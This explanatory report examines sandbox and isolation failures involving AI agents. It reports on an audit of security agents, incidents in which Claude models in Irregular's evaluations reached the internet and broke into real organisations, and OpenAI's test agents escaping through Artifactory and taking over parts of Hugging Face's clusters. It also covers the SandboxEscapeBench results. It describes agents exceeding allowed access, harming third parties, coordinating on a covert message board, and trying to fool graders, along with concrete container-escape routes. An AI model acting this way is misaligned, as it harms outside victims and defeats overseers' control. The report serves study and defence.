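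The attackers first used stolen internal Fireworks credentials to read secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the company's updated bulletin. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a second attack began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, which gave them access to more customer data.

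The stolen material included billing records, unfinished models and parts of datasets. Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and moved some training jobs to an environment with stricter network and storage controls. For some services, it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves.

The attack also affected people who weren't Fireworks customers. The software company Notion had used Fireworks to analyse how people used its AI features, and its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the stolen data included chat transcripts from under 1% of its customers' workspaces. Notion's own systems weren't breached.

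Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe how other criminals attacked exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from applications to different models. The attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

McCarthy and Ramati give a much fuller account of how one attacker got from a container to its host. They don't identify the victim, so it may not have been a machine-learning platform. The attacker stole a service-account token from an application's pod. Like the account in the invented PDF service, this account could create privileged pods with the node's file system attached. The attacker used a new pod to collect every service-account token on the node. One token belonged to a program that manages security certificates, and it let the attacker read the secrets of the system that installs software on the cluster.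 With those secrets, the attacker gained full control of the cluster without needing a flaw in the container runtime or the kernel.

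## How are sandboxes for AI agents configured, and what happened when they were left open?

AI agents often run in ordinary containers, and the people who set them up make many of the same mistakes as operators of build servers and machine-learning platforms. Agents add another risk because a language model decides which commands to run based partly on what it reads. An outsider who controls a file or website that the agent reads can therefore influence what runs in the sandbox without first breaking into it.

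### An audit of twelve security agents

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents that search other computer systems for security weaknesses. Most of them consist of an orchestrator, which runs the language model and holds its access keys, and a worker, which carries out the model's commands and is usually a Docker container full of hacking tools. The researchers assumed the role of an attacker who controls the system under test and wants to attack the tester's computer.

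The researchers used each tool's default settings unless a safer option was available, so they turned on any optional sandbox or command filter. They also assumed the operator had replaced any default passwords and reset the worker after each job. A careless user's installation could easily be less safe than the ones they studied.

To get code into the worker, the researchers left a program on the target system that looked useful, such as a tool for decrypting a file of passwords. The program had a deliberate vulnerability that let a specially prepared data file run commands. They tried three such programs on six leading models, using the instructions and tools of ten of the agents. The model downloaded and ran the program in 176 of 180 runs and refused to begin the security test in the other four. The safety of these agents therefore depends mostly on what an attacker can do from inside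 the worker.

The researchers found a route from there to the host in 10 of the 12 tools, and the paper explains nine of them:

| Tool | How an attacker could reach the host |
|---|---|
| METATRON, nebula and xalgorix | The tool has no sandbox, so the agent's commands run directly on the host |
| CAI | The container runs in privileged mode and shares the host's network |
| DarkMoon | The worker has the Docker socket |
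| PentAGI | The main agent container has the Docker socket |
| AIRecon | The worker shares the host's network, where it can send commands to an orchestrator that has no password and runs code on the host |
| PentestAgent | The container can write to a host folder of settings, and the host runs commands listed there the next time the tool starts |
| RedAmon | An internal service with no password will start a container of the attacker's choice on the host's network |

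In RedAmon, the attacker gains access to the host's network but not full control of the host. The paper's text gives eight full takeovers, but its results table lists nine. The extra one appears to be PentestGPT, for which the paper describes an attack on the orchestrator but no final step to the host.

None of the nine routes used a flaw in the kernel or the container runtime. CAI's container could be escaped in four ways, each with a single command. One was the cleanup-program technique that Wilhelm published in 2019.

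PentAGI is the clearest example of an insecure default. Its quick-start instructions include an example settings file that turns on the socket mount, so anyone who follows the instructions gives the agent control of the host without deciding to.

The other cases are harder to classify. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix have no isolation boundary that could fail. In AIRecon and RedAmon, the developers left a password off an internal interface. A shared network made that interface reachable, but if operators have no way to add a password, its absence is a software flaw, like the open interface in Docker Desktop.

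Security agents have some reason to run with extra permissions, because network scanners have to build unusual packets. But Pasquini and colleagues found that developers often granted more permissions than the tools needed, or turned on privileged mode for convenience. STRIX, the most popular tool in the sample, runs without privileged mode or the Docker socket. The researchers found no reliable way to reach its host, and it was the only tool whose secrets they couldn't steal.

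Seven of the tools filter the model's commands, for example to keep it away from government websites. These filters didn't restrict an attacker in the worker, because they check only the commands the model proposes. The model can sometimes get around them too, by putting a blocked command, such as a scan of a forbidden address, in a script and running the script.

Pasquini and his co-authors work at Cracken, which sells its own AI platform for testing companies' defences, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with free alternatives. But they list the exact version of each tool and the settings they exploited, so others can check the results. A more important limitation is that they tested only hacking tools. These need more network access than most agents, so 10 out of 12 isn't a fair estimate for AI agents in general.

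Unnecessary permissions also appear in benchmarks for comparing agents. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Most of these let an agent score highly without doing the work. But in AgentBench, the container for a set of database questions runs as root and has access to the Docker socket. It needs neither to compare the agent's answers with the correct ones.

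AgentBench's grading program also runs some answers as Python code. This software flaw alone lets an agent cheat, and combined with the socket, it could let an agent take over the host with a single answer. Wang and colleagues cite this as an example of excessive permissions making other flaws worse, but they don't report that any agent has done it.

### The open path at Irregular

In the best-documented real incidents, nobody was trying to trick the agent. Anthropic regularly tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's system and find a hidden piece of information. Some of these exercises run in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

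Anthropic began checking its own records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet from Irregular's environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a seventh in August.

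| Model | How it reached the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run, January 2026) | By the same route as the internal research model | Found a password in a file, gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Directly from its container | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied user data |
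| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | With credentials it found during the exercise | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and used credentials stolen from one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| Internal research model (one run) | Through the exercise's target machines, which had internet access | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems |

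The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic, the prompts didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise or where the models could search. Anthropic blames the open network on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

The break-ins needed little skill. The models guessed weak passwords, used interfaces that had no password, and read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left public. Mythos 5 worked much harder to get its package onto PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account, and most email providers required a phone number. The model looked for free numbers, then tried to get money to buy one, and eventually found a provider that didn't require one. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies that scan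 new packages for malware. One company's scanner exposed credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

In two of the incidents, the model searched for other targets because its original target had become unavailable. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disconnected its own target by assigning it an address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but Anthropic had misconfigured the quit command. The model tried seven more times, then kept working until it had used up its allowance of text. In later replays of the research model's run, Anthropic gave the model a working way to quit, and it always quit within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. A second configuration error, unrelated to the network, may therefore have contributed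 to the January break-in.

Neither company knew about the open path until late July, about six months after that break-in. The path stayed open after the break-in, and the research model used it months later. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victim organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

Anthropic initially missed the January run because the AI agent it used to choose transcripts for review overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing of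 similar or greater severity. It doesn't rule out less serious cases or any that the initial scan missed.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the exercise in which models attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of an invented one. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) covered this account on August 17, before Anthropic had announced the January case. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real business. It missed the match in this case because the real company's domain wasn't widely known.

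Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of steps. It says its monitoring missed them because security software looks for signs of an attack, and a hacking exercise consists almost entirely of attacks. A monitor has to detect that one attack among thousands has the wrong target. Customers also usually want results within two or three days, which leaves little time for people to read the transcripts.

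Irregular writes that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that each incident involved a different one. Anthropic's version fits the details better, since the malicious package had nothing to do with a company's name. A more careful name check could have prevented the four Opus 4.7 runs but not the other three. Internet access was the common factor, and Irregular agrees that most of the problems came from its controls on that access.

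Irregular defends giving models controlled internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be unrealistic. The misunderstanding may have arisen because one company considered access a normal part of the exercise and the other assumed there was none.

Models from a few of Irregular's other customers attacked the same domain. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported Google's in September. Irregular, which doesn't name its customers, wrote in its August account that the disclosures since July 30 all concerned the same underlying issue. Meta's case may therefore stem from the same mistake, and a count of isolation failures based on company announcements could include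 that mistake more than once.

### Was the network or the model to blame?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company reasoned that its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, so it could arguably have been reasonable for the models to treat the real systems they found as simulated.

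In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes the models' conduct as misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly even when this could harm others.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly wrote that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

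Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

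Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited access. The model apparently took permission into account when told it was denied, but hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

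The research model stopped after it recognised the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop looks more like luck.

These experiments are limited because another Claude model invented the replies from outside systems in the longer replays, and language models did much of the scoring. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it had little commercial reason to replace a favourable explanation with a worse one. In September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

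The break-ins needed both an open network and a model that would attack what it found there. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a different model might have done no harm with the same access. When Anthropic gave other models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time.

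Under the necessary-cause rule, the misconfiguration and the model's conduct therefore both count as causes of the harm. Changing the model would have been a less reliable remedy than closing the network. Opus 5 nearly always continued when Anthropic placed it in the research model's position. A closed network would have protected outsiders whatever the model did.

Opus 4.7 had direct internet access from the start, so its conduct explains the damage but not the isolation failure. Mythos 5 and the research model had to find their own way out, one with credentials and the other through the target machines. None of the models needed to exploit a flaw in the software that enforced the boundary. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That fairly describes how the network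 came to be open, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers once they were online.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, help separate the two causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions against outside systems. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

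OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also overstepped in the institute's tests. According to OpenAI, the model registered accounts with outside internet services and used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, which it considers a possible cause.

The institute had opened the network on purpose, so these cases don't count as isolation failures caused by misconfiguration. But they weaken the argument that Mythos 5 behaved badly at Irregular only because its prompt wrongly said it was offline. When the institute replayed its own test and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise, the model was no less likely to attack.

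## How much of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion depended on unknown vulnerabilities?

The models in Irregular's tests went online through paths that people had left open. In July 2026, however, agents running OpenAI's models escaped a test environment by exploiting flaws that the software's maker didn't know about. They then broke into Hugging Face and gained administrative access to parts of its Kubernetes infrastructure. The escape is the strongest known counterexample to the claim that isolation usually fails through misconfiguration, although much of what happened inside Hugging Face supports it.

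The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a description of a flaw in a program and must build an attack that exploits it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study, and they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material.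 They used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts for technical details of the break-in.

### Two months of warnings

The test containers had no direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could connect to the internet, and many containers logged in to it with the same credential.

OpenAI found that agents had been misusing the server since at least May. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, a form of server-side request forgery. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied there.

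By May 26, agents had used a request-forgery flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents used the shared credential and an unknown flaw in the way Artifactory renewed access tokens to gain administrator access to it. A security alert the next day led responders to the ExploitGym test. The responders found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents continued until their traffic knocked the Artifactory server offline late on July 4.

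OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and every agent could still reach a server connected to the internet.

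### How the agents got online

Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. OpenAI attributes the July escape to a separate flaw in Artifactory that was also unknown at the time. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's notes for a repaired version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. OpenAI's review may have found some of these, so the number doesn't show how many the agents used.

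On July 9, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their containers. OpenAI doesn't explain how. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but they allowed connections to Artifactory, a server that the agents could exploit to forward their requests, so the agent went through it instead.

The agents also set up a new message board by creating folders in Artifactory and using the folder names as messages. This needed only the access required to install packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 joined the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

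Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool the grader.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the answers, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, a close reading of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts in this test, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

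The agents prepared the attack from a computer outside OpenAI. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Modal said that anyone on the internet could have used this customer's sandboxes. The agents got root access inside the customer's container but did not break Modal's own isolation. They already had internet access, but the application let them run scripts and send kinds of requests that they couldn't send through Artifactory.

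### From a dataset to the clusters

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens could be used to upload files. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its own files, including credentials. At 16:07 UTC that day, another agent used a second flaw in the dataset software to run commands on a server.

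Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described both flaws as ways to run code. As Elastic notes, the company's later timeline corrected this, saying that the first flaw only disclosed files. Agents used credentials from the first flaw to read some private data, but the takeover of the clusters began with the second. Agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the dataset-processing servers, each a pod in a Kubernetes cluster.

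From inside a pod, the agents could query the cloud metadata service and get the node's credentials. They used these to log in to the cluster's control interface as the node. Trinh and Nguyen had described this route in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023), and in August 2026 they added a note that the agents had followed it.

The node's credentials didn't give access to the whole cluster. A GPT-5.6 agent that used them could read information about its own node and pod, but the cluster refused its requests for secrets. Agents running the research model got further by requesting tokens for other service accounts, which Kubernetes allows some programs to do. One of these accounts belonged to a storage driver and could create pods anywhere in the cluster.

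According to trackr.live, the agents used that permission to start a privileged pod with the host's files attached. This gave them root access to the node, and they spread to eleven nodes. OpenAI instead describes an agent that entered a privileged pod through the kubelet. This may have been a second route to the host or a different description of the same one.

Shortly before midnight on July 11, an agent used a pod's service-account token to read the credential for a tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. The tool listed about 54 destinations, but the agents didn't take control of all of them. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face, as quoted by trackr.live, says the agents gained full administrative rights on two clusters within a second of each other. The agents went from one pod to several clusters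 in under 13 hours.

They also collected keys to the company's private network and code repositories. One secret contained 136 keys. The agents found a private signing key, which let them issue their own identity tokens instead of stealing existing ones. They used one of these tokens to download a private 731-megabyte file of test material, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face says they reached five customer datasets, whose names suggest cybersecurity tests, but it found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

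Hugging Face's monitoring connected the suspicious events but didn't rate them serious enough to page the on-call team. The company cut off the agents on July 13. Most had stopped the day before, when a large group of runs ended at the same moment for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until July 20. It had found Hugging Face credentials while investigating an alert about its own systems and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

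### Which links were necessary?

The table lists the links in the order of the systems involved. The last column addresses whether the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face if that link alone had been missing.

| System | Link | Cause | Would removing it have stopped the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credential shared by many workloads | Credential used too widely | No, OpenAI had removed it from new workloads before the July runs |
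| OpenAI | Flaws in Artifactory that gave internet access | Zero-day | Only if the agents had found no other way out |
| OpenAI | Package server that had internet access and that every agent could reach | Network path chosen by OpenAI | Probably |
| OpenAI | Shared folders that let agents exchange messages | Permissions on a shared service | Unclear, since agents could still have worked alone |
| OpenAI | Root access to the virtual machine | Not published | No, agents had gone online the day before |
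| Modal customer | Application without a login | Misconfiguration | Probably not |
| Hugging Face users | Tokens in a public dataset | Leaked credentials | Unclear, since agents had found other leaked tokens before |
| Hugging Face's dataset software | Flaw that disclosed files | Flaw in the company's own service | Unclear, since the second flaw could run commands |
| Hugging Face's dataset software | Flaw that ran commands | Flaw in the company's own service | Not the theft of some data, but probably the takeover of the clusters |
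| Hugging Face's clusters | Node credentials available from the metadata service | Misconfiguration or insecure default | No, but it would have closed one route into the cluster |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Storage driver that could create privileged pods | Excessive permissions | No, but it would have closed one route to the host |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Credential that worked on several clusters | Excessive permissions | No, but it would probably have limited the damage to fewer clusters |
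| Hugging Face's clusters | Signing key and other keys stored in readable secrets | Excessive access to credentials | No, but the agents would have reached less data |

Nine of the thirteen links involved settings, permissions or credentials. This count is a poor measure of their importance, because another analyst could split or combine some of the links. The answers in the last column are more useful, although they are judgements about what the agents would have done next.

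The incident included at least two isolation failures with different causes. The agents left OpenAI's environment through a zero-day vulnerability. At Hugging Face, settings and credentials let code in a pod reach the node and other clusters.

The dataset flaws were part of neither failure, because they let an outsider's code into a pod but didn't help it escape. Hugging Face apparently didn't know about them, so they fit the definition of a zero-day used here. But they were in a service that the company ran itself, and no operator could have prevented the attack by installing an update.

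OpenAI's choice of network path is harder to classify. Under the narrow definition of misconfiguration, the first isolation failure counts as a zero-day, because Artifactory was designed to provide packages, not general internet access. The necessary-cause rule would also count the network path as a cause, because a flaw in Artifactory couldn't have given the agents internet access if the server had been offline.

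The path to the internet through Artifactory was probably easier to remove than the flaws. Agents had gone online through the server in May and become its administrators in June. After OpenAI repaired it, they got back online through it within hours. Fixing any single flaw would have helped only until the agents found the next one, but cutting off the server's internet access would have blocked all of these routes. Agents might still have found another way online. On May 26, for example, agents in an unrelated run had misused a different service that gave some workloads limited web access.

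Without a leaked user token, agents might have been unable to upload the malicious dataset. They tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI hasn't found a case in which they succeeded. Still, revoking the 14 leaked tokens in one dataset might only have delayed the attack, because an agent had used an exposed token on May 13 and others had found six on May 26.

The later weaknesses determined how far the agents could spread from the first pod, but removing them would not have kept the agents out of that pod. A privileged pod and a powerful token similarly determined how far the break-in could spread in the 2025 cryptocurrency theft that Google Cloud investigated.

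### The separate activity on July 19

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity didn't contribute to the Hugging Face compromise, and the most serious part happened on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. The causes of these attacks therefore don't belong in the table.

In one run that day, agents noticed that the machine hosting an Artifactory container had a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and became root on the host. The vulnerability was already known, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a fix was available for the Linux distribution it used.

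In another run, agents using a different unreleased model found signing-key material in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Earlier agents had stolen the key on July 13 through another zero-day in Artifactory and left it there, along with code for forging tokens. The key still worked on July 19, so the new agents could make themselves administrators without exploiting that flaw again.

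The agents then took control of a Kubernetes cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal environment to the internet. An alert about unusual requests finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

A third attack on OpenAI's systems began on July 9. Agents used a zero-day to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with one they controlled. They were trying to get the test's target machine to run the image so that they could complete their task, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

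### Were the new flaws or the ordinary weaknesses decisive?

OpenAI initially emphasised the models' skill. When it admitted responsibility on July 21, it called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also said in this first statement that the models had used further zero-days to reach Hugging Face's servers.

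If the intrusion depended on previously unknown vulnerabilities, careful configuration can't be relied on to contain such agents. Willison concluded that the best models, without extra guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

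Security engineers have argued that the incident was much more ordinary. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic failure to keep systems apart, because OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but connected them all to a service with network access. He points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as browser sandboxes, assume attackers will eventually get through, so they add further defences to limit the damage.

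trackr.live makes a similar argument about Hugging Face. Once the agents could run commands there, almost every step used a credential that the system was supposed to accept or a permission that somebody had already granted. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that exposed service credentials did most of the work after the agents had gained a foothold.

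There is good evidence that the intrusion depended on an unknown vulnerability at OpenAI's boundary, where the controls on direct internet access worked and the agents needed a flaw in Artifactory to get around them. At Hugging Face, the evidence points more to ordinary weaknesses, since a published technique and excessive permissions were enough to extend control from one pod to a cluster.

By July 7, an unknown flaw in Artifactory was a foreseeable risk, even though nobody could have named the particular flaw. OpenAI had seen agents go online through its internal package server six weeks before the July tests, and it had just learned that they had taken control of the server. Horatau's criticism of OpenAI still benefits from hindsight, since most companies would regard such a server as a sensible precaution.

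The agents' abilities also made a difference at Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists daily counts of reconstructed actions that total about 17,600, including 7,677 on July 11 alone. A human attacker could have followed the same route, but would probably have tried fewer paths and taken longer to replace the ones that failed. Hugging Face concluded that attacks at this speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

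In its security lessons, OpenAI advises organisations to assume that models can find unknown flaws and attack the security controls themselves, so each protection should have several independent backups. It also warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. It still considers familiar measures such as limited permissions, separate networks and strong authentication essential.

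OpenAI also acknowledges that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if a workload can reach another, connected service. It has since redesigned its test environment. Because settings change, it recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep checking that important protections work.

OpenAI's claims about detection are less certain. It says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on June 27 staff had traced an alert to the same test and let the test continue.

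## How well do AI models find and exploit each kind of weakness?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used both previously unknown flaws and ordinary weak settings. We can't tell from one incident which kind AI models exploit more reliably, because nobody controlled which weaknesses the agents would meet. Benchmark designers can measure this by planting one weakness in each test and counting how often a model gets out. Few such benchmarks exist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only six papers that test whether agents can break out of their boundaries or subvert them.

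The most direct evidence comes from SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026 and later updated.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The benchmark has 18 tasks, and each uses a weakness with a documented exploit. Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight involve container runtimes and their settings, and six involve the kernel. The weaknesses include privileged mode, a mounted Docker socket, and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024.

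In each task, the model can run commands inside a container, usually as root. It can connect to the host and the internet but has no search tool. Its task is to escape the container and retrieve a file from the host, which is itself a virtual machine. The model isn't told what the weakness is.

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional who knew about container escapes. Level 1 tasks take less than ten minutes and level 5 tasks take one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were always within two levels of each other.

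In the first round, nine models attempted each task five times, with a budget per attempt of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

### The first results

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in every attempt at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 40%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

The paper's text reports no successes at level 4 or 5, but its full results list two by Opus 4.5 at level 5, both on the same kernel task. During development, Opus 4.5 had solved this task through an easier kernel flaw than the one the researchers intended, which may explain the discrepancy.

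The 40% average combines very different results for settings and software flaws. Two of the seven level 3 tasks gave the container a dangerous capability, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved these in 19 of 20 attempts. The other five used software flaws. One was Dirty Pipe, a 2022 kernel flaw that lets a program overwrite files it should only be able to read, and the models solved it in 9 of 10 attempts. They never solved the other four, which included both runc flaws. The expert had rated all seven tasks as equally hard, so difficulty for people alone doesn't explain why the models did better with settings.

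### What changed with newer models

Marchand and colleagues soon tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, escaped at least once in every task and in 84% of all its attempts.

Sorting the published results by cause makes the change clearer. Eight tasks rely on settings or permissions, and ten on a software flaw with a CVE number. The percentages below are averages of the individual tasks' success rates.

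| Model | Tokens per attempt | Settings and permissions | Known software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% |

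AI models can escape through known software flaws as well as misconfigurations, though seven of the nine models in the first round never exploited a software flaw. In the later results, Mythos Preview escaped through the 2024 runc flaw in all five attempts and through the 2019 one in three. Misconfigurations are still easier to exploit, and they are the only way out that the weaker models found.

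Some of the improvement probably came from the larger token budget. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by a similar amount, and the older models were never tested with 100 million. The results therefore don't show how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.5 with the same budget.

Human difficulty ratings also became a poor guide to how well models performed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4, where every other model scored zero. In one of the two level 4 tasks, the agent has to plant a doctored program in its own container and wait for a scheduled job on the host to copy files out, and it can't make that job run sooner by attacking the kernel or the runtime.

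All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with the model breaking its own sandbox and losing the ability to run commands. The other newer models did the same in about half to two-thirds of their failures. The researchers count this as a failure because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access.

The second column of percentages reflects permissive container settings as well as software flaws. In one level 5 task, for example, the container kept the SYS_ADMIN capability and had no system-call filter, because the agent needed the capability to get out after exploiting the kernel. Docker's default settings would have blocked that last step, and the agent would have had to find another way out.

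### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

To separate finding a weakness from exploiting it, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that named the planted weakness. The hints helped both models greatly when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens to use, which suggests that searching takes up much of a short attempt. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers hypothesize that GPT-5 learns useful information about the system while it searches, and that a hint can make it stop looking too early.

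An outsider could supply the same kind of hint by hiding instructions in a file that an agent reads. The agent might then use a mounted socket at once, when it would otherwise have run out of budget before finding the socket.

### Routes the testers hadn't planned

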